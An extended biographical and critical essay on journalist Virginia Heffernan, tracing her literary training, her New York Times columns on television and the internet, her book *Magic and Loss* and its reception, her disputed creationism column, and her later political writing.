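# Virginia Heffernan: from a Harvard doctorate in English to writing about technology and AI

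## Who is Virginia Heffernan, and what did she take from literary study?

Virginia Heffernan (born August 8, 1969) is an American journalist and cultural critic who has written about television, the internet, politics and artificial intelligence. She worked at The New York Times from 2003 to 2011, first as a television critic and later as a columnist on digital culture, and has since written for Yahoo News, Politico, Wired and the Los Angeles Times. Her book *Magic and Loss* (2016) treats the internet as a collective work of art. She trained in English literature rather than engineering or policy, and that training shows in nearly everything she writes.

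### Close reading, and what it applies to

Heffernan comes from Hanover, New Hampshire, where her father, James Heffernan, taught English at Dartmouth College. She earned her first degree, in English and philosophy, from the University of Virginia in 1991. She then went to Harvard, where she earned a master's in 1993 and a doctorate in 2002. Nine years between the two is long even for a doctorate in English, and it took her that long in large part because she held a string of jobs in New York.

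The basic skill of her discipline is close reading, which means paying detailed attention to a text's wording, form and references. It can be traced fairly clearly to the 1920s, when the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards gave undergraduates poems they had never seen, with the author's name and all context removed, and asked them to write about what was on the page. He published the results as *Practical Criticism* in 1929. According to Literary Review's *Critics in the House*, even clever students who knew some literature could not interpret or judge the poems. Close reading was the remedy, and a loose group known as the New Critics, which included Allen Tate, Robert Penn Warren, William Empson and T. S. Eliot, made it the standard way to study literature. The Millions' *Nothing Outside the Text* (2021) follows their influence from Yale, Cambridge and Kenyon College to the school exercise on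 symbolism in *The Great Gatsby*.

Johanna Winant, who taught the method at West Virginia University, recalls in an essay excerpted by Longreads that her students needed a few weeks, and some courage, before they would point to a spot on the page and say they had noticed something. An idea came after that. The reader starts with a detail (an odd word, a repetition, a borrowed phrase), asks what it is doing there, and only then makes a claim about the whole.

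Heffernan learned this from Helen Vendler (1933–2024), one of the Harvard teachers she credits, whom Richards had mentored when Vendler was a graduate student there in the late 1950s. Vendler had studied chemistry and mathematics before turning to poetry, and had written or edited 31 books by 2015, according to the Harvard Gazette's *It seemed to me miraculous that you could actually hear Shakespeare*. She called her approach "reading from the point of view of a writer," a phrase her former student Stephanie Burt discusses in Library of America's *Putting the Poem First*. The reader treats each word as a choice the writer could have made differently. The other two teachers Heffernan names focused less on individual poems. Philip Fisher was known for his studies of the American novel, and Marc Shell for comparing money with language, as two systems of tokens that hold value only while people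 accept them.

Heffernan says she took from all three a principle about what critics can study. She told Craig Lambert, for Harvard Magazine's *Profile of Virginia Heffernan*, that students in the 1990s learned that "all texts—from self-help books to Tolstoy—are susceptible to critical methodology," and that this became for her "an article of faith." A critic can ask the same questions of a diet book as of *Anna Karenina* (who is speaking, to whom, in what inherited form) without supposing that the two are equally good. But the principle does remove a reason for ignoring popular work. If self-help is open to analysis, so is a soap opera, and it is hard to see what would be excluded.

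Heffernan goes a step beyond what she was taught. She told Lambert that when she cannot see why something is interesting, "it's my failing." Lambert admired this generous rule as something many critics lack. But a critic who assumes that everything is worth attention is poorly placed to say when something isn't.

Heffernan brought the habits and vocabulary of literary study into journalism, along with the principle. To review television, she records a program and stops it repeatedly to take notes, which she compares to literary analysis with eyes and ears added. Sam Sifton, an editor at the Times, once sent back a draft containing the word "chthonic" (of the underworld) with a reminder that she couldn't use words that would stop a reader on the A train. The gossip site Gawker called her columns pretentious. She admitted to Lambert that she sometimes hesitates over a word because she knows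 it adds to that impression, but uses it anyway.

### A dissertation about money

Her dissertation is titled *The Threat of American Life: Literary Defensiveness at the Turn of the Nineteenth Century*. The "turn" is around 1900 rather than 1800, since she described the subject to David Tebaldi of Mass Humanities as American naturalist fiction. Naturalist novels show people shaped by forces larger than themselves, such as heredity, poverty and the market. Money is a subject throughout the fiction of these years. Alison Shonkwiler's dissertation *The financial imaginary*, a separate study on an overlapping subject, dates the American "economic novel" from 1885 to 1912 and reads William Dean Howells, Henry James, Frank Norris and Theodore Dreiser as examples.

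Heffernan used a method "briefly, thrillingly known as the New Economic Criticism," which applies economic ideas to literary texts. She wanted to find out how price inflation informs novels written in times of boom and bust. A 2016 biography from *Episode 182* of the podcast The Virtual Memories Show describes her topic more broadly as "financial dynamics in American novels." These descriptions make the topic clear enough, but the thesis remains unclear because neither explains the threat or the defensiveness in the title.

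Even so, her choice of topic suggests that she had learned to look closely at the words and then ask what was happening to prices when they were written. The first habit came from Richards, who had stripped the context away from the poem, and the second from the New Economic Criticism, which put much of it back. Traces of this training appear in her conversation years later. When Tebaldi raised the complaint that social networks were killing off ideas, Heffernan answered with a joke about inflation, saying that the technology world had "priced ideas" so high that Marshall McLuhan, the great media theorist of the 1960s, probably couldn't have got into TED, the conference of short talks.

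### A terminal in New Hampshire

She had been online since long before Harvard because of where she grew up. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Life of the Cybermind* (1995) dates the start of the college's time-sharing system to 4 a.m. on May 1, 1964, when it solved the same simple arithmetic problem from two terminals at once. Time-sharing lets many people use one computer by switching among their programs so quickly that each user seems to have it to herself. History of Computer Communications attributes this illusion to the speed of computers compared with that of people. A family with access to such a system could use it from home with just a telephone and a terminal, a screen and keyboard that relied on a computer elsewhere.

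The Heffernans kept a Zenith Z-19 terminal on a built-in desk in the parents' bedroom. In *Behold the Zenith Z-19* (The Paris Review, 2016), Heffernan describes how a rubber-lined coupler held the telephone receiver and connected her to the mainframe at Dartmouth's Kiewit Computing Center. There she found Xcaliber, which hosted Conference XYZ, or "the Con," a game by the college's system programmers that had turned into a chatroom. She called herself Athena. She and the other players teased one another, quarreled, and traded pictures made of ampersands. Her parents limited the children to an hour of television a day, which she and her brother wailed about, but she writes that she was "never not at" the terminal.

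Heffernan readily admits that she wasn't programming anything. She valued the Con for "other people," and there she learned manners, such as when to use capitals and how to behave when everyone can read the reply. She therefore first learned about networks as a user, through conversation, more than a decade before most Americans had heard of the internet.

Heffernan gives the date as 1979 and says she was ten, which can only be true of the last months of that year. Midway through the essay she doubts the date, because Zenith's computer division began only in 1979, and she wonders whether she is "trying too hard to seem like a prodigy." She then defends it by recalling a red Heathkit logo on the casing. Zenith had bought Heathkit, and the earliest Z-19s carried the Heathkit name. A childhood memory of a logo is weak evidence, though. *Author Argues Internet Is 'The Great Masterpiece Of Civilization'*,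 from Wisconsin Public Radio, has her using a computer at nine. But Athena professed a disdain for Reaganomics in the chatroom, which puts that conversation in the 1980s. The essay covers her life from ten to fourteen, so all of this can fit together, and 1979 or soon afterward seems a fair reading.

The essay also shows her method, since she reads the terminal much as Vendler's students read a poem. She starts with the other meanings of the word "terminal" and objects to calling the machine a monitor. She disputes Wikipedia's picture of it, in which the screen looks olive drab, "but drab it was not." She remembers misreading the logo as "Healthkit" and finds meaning in the mistake. The essay would be of little use to an engineer, but it describes what a screen felt like to a child in 1979.

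### The magazine years

Heffernan's move into journalism was partly an accident. In *Virginia Heffernan on Her Career, Tina Brown, Harvey Weinstein*, an interview published by the trade site Mediabistro in April 2003, she told Lizzie Skurnick that graduate school had left her "just a little disillusioned" and that she went to New York for a summer to work in a bookstore. She was reading Janet Malcolm's *The Journalist and the Murderer* there when a journalist named Rob Boynton struck up a conversation, and it occurred to her that journalism could be a profession. At a party she heard that The New Yorker had just fired a fact-checker. She wrote to a friend of a friend at the magazine, got work, and sat in Malcolm's office because space was short.

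She described this to Tebaldi as a year off and said that she "absolutely thought" she would be an academic. The two accounts differ more in tone than in facts.

A fact-checker confirms every checkable statement in an article and proposes new wording for any that fail. Heffernan told Skurnick that these repairs could feel like "really interesting puzzles," and that she had always thought she might like to be a copyeditor or a lexicographer. According to The Virtual Memories Show, she also checked fiction. The job suited her training because a fact-checker goes through another person's sentences word by word and needs a reason for every change.

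Heffernan started at The New Yorker before she received her doctorate, though none of her accounts gives the year. When she later asked Tina Brown for work, she reminded Brown that she had been a fact-checker under her at the magazine. Brown edited The New Yorker from 1992 to 1998, and Harvard did not award Heffernan's degree until 2002. Her author page at the Los Angeles Times, *Virginia Heffernan*, is therefore wrong to say that she started there after her doctorate.

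After that year she went back to Harvard to finish her required teaching, and then moved to Brooklyn, planning on some "get-rich-quick scheme" that would pay for the dissertation. She took odd projects instead. The last was a book by Michael Eisner, then the head of Disney, for which she phoned people at the Oscars from an apartment that was starting to look shabby. Then she read that Brown was starting a magazine, Talk, with Miramax, Harvey Weinstein's film company. Heffernan asked for a job as a researcher, and the magazine promoted her to associate editor just before its 1999 launch. (The Virtual Memories Show calls her articles editor, perhaps a later title.) She assigned stories, killed some of them, and helped with movie deals, because Talk was based on synergy, the hope that Miramax might turn its articles into films. She described herself to Skurnick as "the last, pathetic, and only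 believer" in it.

A conversation with the novelist Helen DeWitt ended that period. DeWitt mentioned that she had worked at Taco Bell to finish *The Last Samurai*, and Heffernan decided that she should finish her dissertation. She estimates that she left Talk about two years before she graduated, so around 2000. She more or less ran out of money. A friend brought her onto an MTV documentary about Matthew Shepard, the gay student murdered in Wyoming in 1998. Heffernan wrote the film, *Matthew's Murder*, which was nominated for an Emmy. The friend then recommended her to VH1, MTV's sister channel, where she wrote voice-overs for countdown shows such as *100 Most Shocking Moments in Rock & Roll*, first as a freelancer and then full-time. She told Lambert that she took Amtrak a lot in these years, traveling between New York and Harvard.

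Her work on countdown shows, rather than her doctorate, made her a critic. Jacob Weisberg of the online magazine Slate wanted a television columnist who had written for the medium and knew how people made it. Her first two columns, on Rosie O'Donnell and on dating shows, led readers on Slate's message board to call for her resignation, which delighted Weisberg. At about the same time, she took an editing job at Harper's, the monthly that Lewis Lapham edited from 1976 to 2006, with one short break, according to Harper's Magazine. She worked there by day and watched television and wrote at night. She also published a piece in The New Yorker without realizing that this counted as working for the competition. The arrangement could not last, and she resigned from Harper's in October, almost certainly in 2002. She gave Skurnick no year, but she was speaking in the spring of 2003 and had only recently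 got used to freelancing again.

In June 2002 the Columbia Journalism Review had already put her on its list of "Ten Young Editors to Watch." She told Skurnick that she had become confident as an editor well before she became confident as a writer, and that she had thought of herself as a behind-the-scenes person until Weisberg proposed the column.

She was also trying to do more reporting, and to get over what she called her "sit-in-my-house-and-stare-at-the-object-mode." The phrase describes close reading well, though she meant it as a criticism of herself. Still, she said she would probably remain a critic first. That September she left Slate for The New York Times. She had never worked for a daily paper, but by her account the Times assumed that anyone who could keep up with Slate could handle the deadlines.

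## How did a television critic become a critic of the internet?

Heffernan spent her first years at the Times reviewing television for the daily paper, a job she shared with Alessandra Stanley. Much of what she was watching then moved onto the web. She followed it there, and spent her later years at the paper writing about digital culture.

Heffernan tried to watch television the way ordinary viewers do. In 2007 she told Harvard Magazine that she worked from home four days out of five and avoided meeting producers and stars. She said she watched about five hours of television a day, which she gave as the national average. Many of her subjects were mainstream. *American Idol*, she wrote, had shown that Americans still had "a hymnal of Top 40 hits that we might open in unison."

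### A soap opera and a John Cheever story

In the fall of 2004, Heffernan reviewed *Desperate Housewives*, a new ABC soap opera about the women of a suburban street. She opened with the plot of John Cheever's "The Housebreaker of Shady Hill," the title story of a 1958 collection, in which a man in a comfortable suburb loses his job and starts burgling his neighbors. She then called the show "a clever throwback" to Cheever's "suburban gothic" and admired it for ignoring the prime-time rule that drama should be topical.

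Seen beside Cheever, the show is a late example of a form about fifty years old, in which the lawns are neat and something is badly wrong indoors. As a report on American women in 2004, it looks dated and a bit silly. The comparison also helps to explain the suspense. Heffernan noticed that the show worked "by threatening its characters with banishment," as the best reality television does. Cheever's burglar also belongs only for now, and he steals from his neighbors so that he can go on living next door to them.

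Heffernan thus analyzes a short story, a soap opera and the elimination show together, applying the principle she took from Harvard. The review is weaker as evidence about the people who made the show, because she called the show a tribute to Cheever, and a resemblance can't establish that the writers intended one.

In an NPR interview, *Cat videos and all, the internet may be humankind's greatest masterpiece* (MPR News, 2016), Heffernan recalled that while the Times's arts pages discussed television's palette, structure and language, other parts of the paper ran articles on how it shortened attention spans and made people fat and lazy. She later encountered the same complaint about attention spans, this time about the internet.

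### Why YouTube drew her in

In June 2006 she started Screens, her column and blog on online video. Nearly every television show had an online component by then, and she told Lambert she was excited that television and the internet were coming together. She had also found, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Virginia Heffernan is reinventing tech criticism* (2016), that editors would let her write about culture if she pitched it as technology, which "had seemed to be the masculine form of the word culture."

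YouTube excited her most. She admitted to "almost evangelical" feelings about the site, which by her figures showed 150 to 200 million videos a day to people all over the world, many of whom spoke no English. Dance, opera and sports needed no translation. She thought *Lonelygirl15*, a scripted series that posed as a teenager's video diary, had failed to catch on abroad because it was too talky. She was just as keen on old footage, such as John Coltrane in Düsseldorf in 1960 and Hemingway landing a marlin. One favorite was a British radar technician from the Second World War who told his life story in installments under the name geriatric1927.

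In one Screens column she compared YouTube's taste with that of network television. YouTube, she wrote, had a "slacker aesthetic" and politics that were "mush" (her example was the Free Hugs Campaign, in which strangers offered hugs in public), and it swung between absurdism and "emo." Television had a crisp, white-collar aesthetic and mainstream politics, and it swung between "punchy and sappy." She concluded that YouTube's values were "not intrinsically worse."

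Heffernan's description of television matters more than her description of YouTube. Viewers were so used to the networks that they saw polish as plain competence and amateur video as a failure to achieve it. Heffernan described both in the same terms, claiming only that polish was one taste among others. But it is a stretch to say that a site as large as YouTube has a single, slack taste, and her own favorites, such as John Coltrane, fit that description badly.

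In *Web Guitar Wizard Revealed at Last*, a Times article from August 2006, Heffernan identified the guitarist in a popular YouTube video. The video runs five minutes and twenty seconds and had nearly 7.35 million views. In it, a young man with his eyes hidden by a baseball cap plays a very difficult rock version of Pachelbel's Canon. He called himself funtwo, and viewers kept asking who he was. Heffernan followed clues on the message board of the arranger, a Taiwanese guitarist named Jerry Chang, and on other videos of the piece. They led her to Jeong-Hyun Lim, a largely self-taught 23-year-old living in Seoul, and she checked his playing and appearance against the video. Lim had posted it on a Korean music site in October 2005, and a fan had copied it to YouTube.

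Heffernan wrote as a critic when she described the music. She saw that the piece and its spread online had the same form, since the canon "dramatizes the pleasure of repetition and imitation." In a canon, the first violin plays a phrase and goes on to the next while the second violin takes up the one just finished, and the third follows in turn. Hundreds of guitarists had by then filmed themselves playing Chang's arrangement, many of them on beds, looking down, half hidden by hats or hair. Peter Robles, a composer, told her that people had once learned to play Bach in much the same way, by picking it up from other musicians.

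She is less convincing when she calls the guitarists' modesty "distinctly Asian," a broad conclusion to draw from a few players. Still, three years earlier she had worried about only ever sitting at home and staring at the object, and here she also tracked down the person who had made it.

### Columns in The Medium

In the autumn of 2007 she moved her column to the Times Magazine, where it became The Medium, and the blog's name changed to match in October. The Virtual Memories Show dates the column from 2008 to 2012, but both dates are probably a little late, since she left the Times in 2011.

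One of Heffernan's best-known columns, *Facebook Exodus* (August 2009), opens with a line from Yeats ("Things fall apart; the center cannot hold") and then describes five people who had quit the site. One disliked how nosy it made her, another feared stalkers, and another left without a word. In the full text, which the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted, Heffernan describes several waves of departures. Some users left in 2008, when Facebook lost a popular Scrabble game over copyright. Others left the next winter, when the company seemed to claim permanent ownership of whatever its users posted. The latest to leave were bored or vaguely resentful. She ends by asking whether Facebook will become a ghost town, with marketers picking over what remains.

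The exodus did not happen, and visitor numbers were already evidence against it. *Quitters*, a post on the investor's blog AVC, cited almost 370 million visitors worldwide that July, up 155% in a year. The New York Observer called the departures ordinary churn, according to MediaPost's *As The Web Churns*. Heffernan had conceded in her second paragraph that the overall figures showed no exodus, so the headline overstated her evidence. The column has held up better as a record of why people were uneasy. One friend told her that posts that seemed private could "slip unpredictably into a sort of semipublic status," a complaint that became very common in the following decade.

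In May 2010 she wrote "The Death of the Open Web." Long extracts in All About Jazz's *The Death of the Open Web* show that she built it on a comparison with American cities. She described the web as a crowded commercial city, full of opportunity and riffraff, and Apple's App Store as the new suburb, where people paid for order and seclusion. She called the move to apps "the online equivalent of white flight."

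She developed the idea in *The Digital Revolution* (2011), a talk she wrote for a meeting organized by the Villa Gillet, a cultural center in Lyon. She suggested that many apps were like bottled water, a new way to package and price what people could get free from the tap. Paywalls and invitation-only clubs, she argued, amounted to "a kind of virtual redlining," a reference to the practice of refusing loans to people in poor and Black neighborhoods. People could move to the suburb, go "rural" with vinyl records and paper, or stay in the city, as she chose to do.

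Salon (2010) ridiculed the column, pointing out that an iPhone would be useless if the open web died, because its apps depend on the web. That is a good answer to the column's title, but it doesn't address most of the argument. Heffernan was describing where people chose to spend their time and whom they hoped to avoid there, and when people asked her whether the web was over, she said no. Her comparison to white flight is harder to defend. White flight left cities poorer and Blacker, and she offered resemblances (decay, crowding, fear of strangers) but no evidence about who was buying iPhones.

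### Attention spans

The column that best anticipates her book is "The Attention-Span Myth," published on November 21, 2010. Nicholas Carr had published *The Shallows* that year, arguing that the web was wearing away people's ability to concentrate. Heffernan replied that there was no such thing as an attention span.

Heffernan rejected the idea of an attention span for several reasons. She thought attention depends on its object. In a passage quoted in Experientia's *The attention-span myth*, one child is devoted to drumming but struggles to finish even a chapter of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, while another does brilliantly in algebra but can't make sense of the video game Call of Duty. The ordinary experience of being bored by one thing and absorbed by another explains this, and a "span" in the brain adds nothing. She also thought the idea was moral rather than scientific. In the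 extract that eSchool News (2010) published, she calls attention spans "the digital-age equivalent of souls," which good children have and technology corrupts. Finally, she did not accept that a long attention span was always good. Her example, which readers marked on the annotation site Hypothesis, was Captain Ahab, who is doomed because nothing can distract him.

Her other reasons were historical. In the 2011 talk she recalled that critics had said the same of MTV's quick cuts, and that lovers of the scroll had once thought the codex (the bound book) would make people stupid. She asked rhetorically whether it was in 1938 or 1957 that everyone spent summer afternoons reading Kant in German. For the column she had consulted the media scholar Michael Newman, who had written on worries about attention from *Sesame Street* onward. In *The Attention-Span Myth* (2010), a blog post, Newman said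 he had spent a couple of hours on the correspondence and was a bit disappointed that she cited his article without quoting him.

In a February 2011 Times Magazine piece, quoted in *Web Freedom isn't Free* (Larson, 2011), Heffernan offered a different explanation for one supposed symptom, the decline of long nonfiction: readers stopped paying when the web came along.

Carr replied on his blog, Rough Type, in *Yes, Virginia, there is attentiveness*. He called the idea of a fixed, measurable attention span a straw man that neither he nor anyone else he knew of believed in. He agreed that attention varies with the activity, but argued that constant interruption erodes the steady kind of attention needed to read a long book or repair a watch. He cited Stanford research by Clifford Nass and colleagues suggesting that people who juggle many media at once may get worse at telling important information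 from trivia.

Carr has the stronger argument, though not by as much as he thought. Heffernan's example of two children shows that interest matters, but not that a capacity stays the same over time. The drummer might have found Hemingway easier ten years earlier. Yet as Seth Finkelstein noticed in a comment on Carr's post, Carr too was talking about a general capacity that one activity can damage for the purposes of another. That is fairly close to what Heffernan had said he believed. Experiments are needed to settle whether the damage happens, and her column contained none. Her historical argument works best as a reason for suspicion, because people have raised this alarm about one medium after another. The burden of proof should therefore be on whoever raises it next.

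### *Magic and Loss*

By early 2011, Heffernan was writing a book called *The Pleasures of the Internet*. She left the Times that year, where she had last worked as an opinion writer, and then went to Yahoo News. The book came out in June 2016 under the title *Magic and Loss: The Internet as Art*.

Heffernan had already stated her thesis in the Lyon talk, where she called the internet "the great masterpiece of human civilization" and said it puts to shame the pyramid, the aqueduct, the novel, the Chanel suit, the washing machine and cooked meat. She was partly joking, but she kept the claim. In the book she calls the internet "a massive and collaborative work of realist art." It is collaborative because everyone who posts adds to it, and realist because so much of what they add records their world. The word "realist" also reflects her taste. In Literary Hub's *Virginia Heffernan on the Hallucinatory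 Splendor of the Internet*, she said that she had always loved realist fiction, and that as a child she was drawn to very short forms, such as tightly formal poetry and word puzzles.

If the internet is art, critics can judge it as they judge other art. The book's main chapters cover design, text, images, video and music. In the chapter on text, Heffernan defends tweets as "epigrams, aphorisms, maxims," and praises the Kindle because it "keeps the Internet at bay." She treats Instagram pictures as units of speech in a visual dialect that people use to talk to one another. She raves about Hundreds, a puzzle game for phones. As she had with *Desperate Housewives*, she compares unfamiliar things to older forms.

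Heffernan introduces tweets as epigrams, which seems a little at odds with her insistence that digital forms are "not even a rough translation" of their precedents. Justin Ellis quotes that phrase in his Times review of the book, in the excerpt she posted as *Magic and Loss in the NYT Book Review*. She might answer that comparing two forms is also a way to find out where the likeness stops.

What people lose through digitization depends on the material. Heffernan argued in Lyon that writing was a system of symbols long before anyone digitized it, so words lose nothing when they become electrical pulses, and even get closer to thought. A poet might object that a Kindle can shift line breaks. Light and sound, however, reach us as continuous waves, which a digital recording has to sample, and an MP3 file discards part of the sound to save space. Heffernan preferred 35-millimeter film to high-definition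 television, and she missed the range of the human voice on an analog telephone.

By the end of the book, she describes a larger loss. She writes of "the deep feeling that digitization has cost us something very profound," and says that digital connection is illusory and that we are more alone than ever. On The Virtual Memories Show, she called it the "sick feeling you have when you've been online all the time."

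### What reviewers made of it

Most of the praise was for the writing, and a reader could agree with it and still doubt that the internet is a work of art. Louis Menand wrote in The New Yorker that "Heffernan is smart, her writing has flair," that she refers intelligently to Barthes, Aquinas and Proust, and that she knows a lot about the internet and its history. "She is good company," he added. In a New Republic review that Heffernan excerpted as *The Meaning of Online Life*, Anna Wiener loved the sentences and concluded that "the art here is her prose style."

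Others found the book scattered. Publishers Weekly's review, *Magic and Loss*, called it more a memoir than a treatise, broken up into quick takes. Dan Kennedy, in WGBH's *Virginia Heffernan's Magic and Loss Veers From Internet Culture to Immortality* (2016), said reading it felt like randomly browsing the web, and that she had therefore proved Carr right. That would undercut her attention-span column, but a book assembled from a columnist's interests might well have jumped between subjects before the web too.

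Edward Mendelson made a more serious charge in The New York Review of Books, calling Heffernan's book "an ecstatic narrative of submission." He drew on her own account, in which she at first resists the digital world, unwilling to give up "the ideal of the story for the ideal of the system," until an iPod "transformed me and made me digital." He compared the book with Bernard Harcourt's *Exposed*, a book about surveillance published at about the same time. Harcourt protests against what companies and governments do with people's data, while Heffernan, in Mendelson's account, enjoys the spectacle.

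Her last chapter partly answers this criticism. In it she says that we have lost something profound through digitization, which a writer who had simply submitted would not say. Mendelson found the chapter "unexpectedly moving," but he attributed its grief to the loneliness of anyone who tries to live inside an aesthetic spectacle instead of among people with obligations to one another, and not really to the internet. Heffernan had promised "a new aesthetics and associated morality," and the morality is hard to find. The Columbia Journalism Review's critic, who liked the book much more, similarly found that it offers plenty of interpretation but no account of what ought to exist instead, and little about the businesses behind the technology. Her columns on Facebook and the App Store had given those businesses more attention.

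The same critic asked what Heffernan meant by "the internet." The iPod needed it only for the iTunes store, Spritz, a speed-reading program, uses it only as a source of things to read, and the Oculus Rift, a virtual-reality headset, works without it. The critic suggested that her real subject might be digitization or consumer gadgets, and added that she credits the internet with its own tempo and color scheme but never says what they are.

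The book has no good answer to this. Heffernan could have made digitization her subject instead of the internet, since the iPod, the Kindle and the headset all turn something physical into something weightless, which is the magic she describes most often. Most of her individual readings would still hold, but her main claim would not, because a masterpiece that billions of people are making together has to connect them all, and people can listen to an iPod without being connected to anyone.

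## What did she do after the New York Times, and how did politics enter her work?

In February 2012 Heffernan became a national correspondent for Yahoo News, and politics became part of her regular beat. Yahoo was expanding its newsroom for that year's presidential election. It had opened a Washington bureau in April 2011 and formed an alliance with ABC News that October, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Hires NYT's Heffernan* (2012). Dylan Byers of Politico called her arrival Yahoo's "most high-profile move" since it announced the expansion, as quoted in MediaPost's *Masthead Moves* (2012).

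Yahoo wanted her to cover culture and politics from "a digital perspective." That could mean how the campaign played out online or, according to Adweek's *Virginia Heffernan Joins Yahoo! News as National Correspondent*, how new technology was shaping people's everyday decisions. She could therefore cover politics and still write about the internet. Her Connecticut Forum biography lists two columns she wrote there, "Machine Politics" and "Appitude." The first title is a pun on the party machines that once ran American cities by trading favors for votes.

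In June 2013 she began "Glass Menagerie," a series about wearing Google Glass, a pair of eyeglass frames with a tiny display above one eye. The title comes from the Tennessee Williams play, and she called the first installment "Initiation." She wrote from her own experience of wearing the device, a familiar approach for her, and would later write in much the same way about the terminal in her parents' bedroom.

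### The creationism column

Five weeks later she wrote the most disputed article of her career, "Why I'm a Creationist," which Yahoo published on July 11, 2013. Heffernan did not grow up a creationist. She recalled that as a child she found the Big Bang "character-free" ("something exploded") compared with the misadventures of Adam and Eve. She also objected to Darwin, arguing that a hypothesis isn't a fact and that natural selection came down to a tautology, "whatever survives survives." She noted that evolutionary psychologists, who explain human behavior by its value to our ancestors, had contradicted themselves.

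Near the end, she hedged that she guessed she didn't "believe" in a creation lasting a few days, but that it seemed to her as plausible as theoretical astrophysics and was "certainly a livelier tale." She closed with the novelist Yann Martel's summary of his *Life of Pi*: life is a story, you can choose your story, and "a story with God is the better story."

The column is a good test of her method because it applies the Harvard principle that critics can study any text to a hard case. A critic can compare Genesis with *On the Origin of Species* and fairly say that one has better characters. Few of her opponents would have minded that comparison, but they objected when she went on to treat the livelier story as the one to believe.

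Laura Helmuth put the objection most bluntly in Slate, writing that "Creationism is magic and evolution is facts." The blog Why Evolution Is True reprints the passage in *Heffernan's creationism* (2013). The science writer Carl Zimmer argued with Heffernan on Twitter. She told him that her beliefs were stories, a "hodgepodge of magic & facts—like what you believe," and that she aimed "to be kind." One commenter on the blog, who had also argued with her on Twitter, said she answered with references to the philosophers Richard Rorty and Michel Foucault. He took her to mean that science is one more story with no special access to reality.

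Her specific complaints about Darwin don't hold up well. Hypotheses in every science can be false. In Scientific American's *Want good reasons to be a Creationist?*, a blogger answered her by citing the philosopher Heather Douglas, for whom accepting a claim means that scientists have no reason to expect more research to overturn it, and that the only doubt left is the general doubt about all knowledge from experience. The charge of tautology also fails, because biologists predict that particular inherited traits will help organisms survive in particular conditions, and some of those predictions turn out wrong, which a tautology never could. On evolutionary psychology, Nathan Schneider pointed out in HuffPost that she had judged evolution by "its most reckless present-day progeny" and ignored the much better-founded science behind it.

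Some readers wondered whether she was joking. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who runs Why Evolution Is True, decided she wasn't. He compared the column with the physicist Alan Sokal's 1996 hoax, a nonsense article that a cultural studies journal printed, but found only the usual creationist arguments in Heffernan's piece and nothing to tip off an alert reader. He is probably right, but she put the word "believe" in quotation marks, which makes it hard to call the column a plain statement of faith.

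In Religion Dispatches' *"I'm a Creationist," Says Former Times Tech Writer, Heffernan*, Michael Schulson thought that religious readers had more reason to be offended than scientists did. He wrote that committed creationists at least know their ideas have consequences, including for school lessons and research money, while Heffernan had treated such ideas flippantly, "with intellect but no care." Her flippancy bothered him more than her ignorance of biology because she writes stories for a living.

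A week after the column appeared, Andrew Brown partly defended her in the Guardian, under a headline that called her creationism wrong but sensible. He dismissed her case against evolution and added that she was "certainly not a young-earth creationist." He thought she was looking for stories that would hearten people in their ordinary lives, and that religion gave her those where science didn't. Schneider also sympathized and agreed that nobody can live by theory alone. But he doubted that she had to choose between a story with God in it and one with science, since Thomas Aquinas had spent his life fitting Aristotle's natural philosophy to Christian belief.

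Brown explains well why a person might prefer Genesis, but doesn't answer Helmuth's objection. Close reading can show how Darwin argues and what Adam and Eve offer a child, but it can't settle whether species share ancestors. Darwin presents evidence that they do, including fossils and anatomy, but testing it means examining the fossils and the animals as well as his sentences. This limit had seldom mattered when Heffernan was a television critic, since a review of *Desperate Housewives* doesn't depend on whether the story is true. It had begun to matter in her column on attention spans, where the question also needed experiments, and it mattered a great deal on the question of common ancestry.

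Gawker warned that the column would erode her credibility. It surely did among science writers, but it hurt her reputation as a stylist less. In October 2014, Ben Yagoda listed her among his top candidates for "best living writer of English prose" in The Chronicle of Higher Education.

### Politico, Wired and the Los Angeles Times

She had left Yahoo by early 2016. According to an undated biography on Edge, the literary agent John Brockman's online salon, she was writing for the Times Magazine again and working as editorial director of West Studios. From then on she held several part-time positions at once, and the dates are harder to establish.

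She was probably an occasional essayist at Politico. The program for *Live Recording of Slate's "Trumpcast"*, a festival event in September 2018, lists her as a contributing editor at Politico and a columnist at Fast Company, a business magazine. Magazines usually give the title of contributing editor to outside writers they publish now and then. According to an author biography at Quartz, she wrote on digital culture and politics for Politico, more or less her beat at Yahoo.

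Her columns in Wired and the Los Angeles Times seem to have begun later than 2015, the date reference works usually give. Neither the Connecticut Forum's biography, written shortly before her book came out in 2016, nor the 2018 festival program mentions either column, though short biographies leave things out. Wired had certainly published her by January 2018, when it ran "Our Best Hope for Civil Discourse Online Is... Reddit," which Longform recommended. The article was about Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to talk them out of it. In July 2013, Heffernan had refused to be talked out of an opinion of her own.

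In Wired she wrote about as wide a range of subjects as she had in her Times column. "Romancing the Stones," from the November 2021 issue, is about Pangaea Proxima, the supercontinent that geologists think may form about 250 million years from now. A podcast still listed Wired beside her name in late 2025, but an author's note from February 2026 did not mention the magazine, so she may no longer write for it regularly.

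The Los Angeles Times column was more political and more frequent. Her author page there lists nine columns between July 9 and September 3, 2021, roughly one a week. Most were about politics, including the infrastructure bill, the Capitol attack, critical race theory and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Others were about the cryptocurrency Ethereum, American rainfall, and whether listeners can separate Eric Clapton's music from his statements about vaccines. The newest item on the page is a Spanish translation from September 8, 2021, and the column seems to have ended around then.

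The best known of these columns is "What can you do about the Trumpites next door?" (February 5, 2021), in which she wondered how to respond to the kindness of right-wing neighbors a month after the attack on the Capitol. She directed some of the criticism at herself, but the broadcasters Tucker Carlson and Megyn Kelly still attacked the column. Eight years earlier, when she wrote about creationism, the conservative press had generally defended her.

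### *Trumpcast*

*Trumpcast*, Slate's podcast about Donald Trump, had made her politics much more public by then. Sources disagree about when she joined. October 2018 is a common date, but Jack Meyer writes in *Virginia Heffernan's Sonic Deep Dives Into Pop Culture* (2022) that she co-hosted for most of four years.

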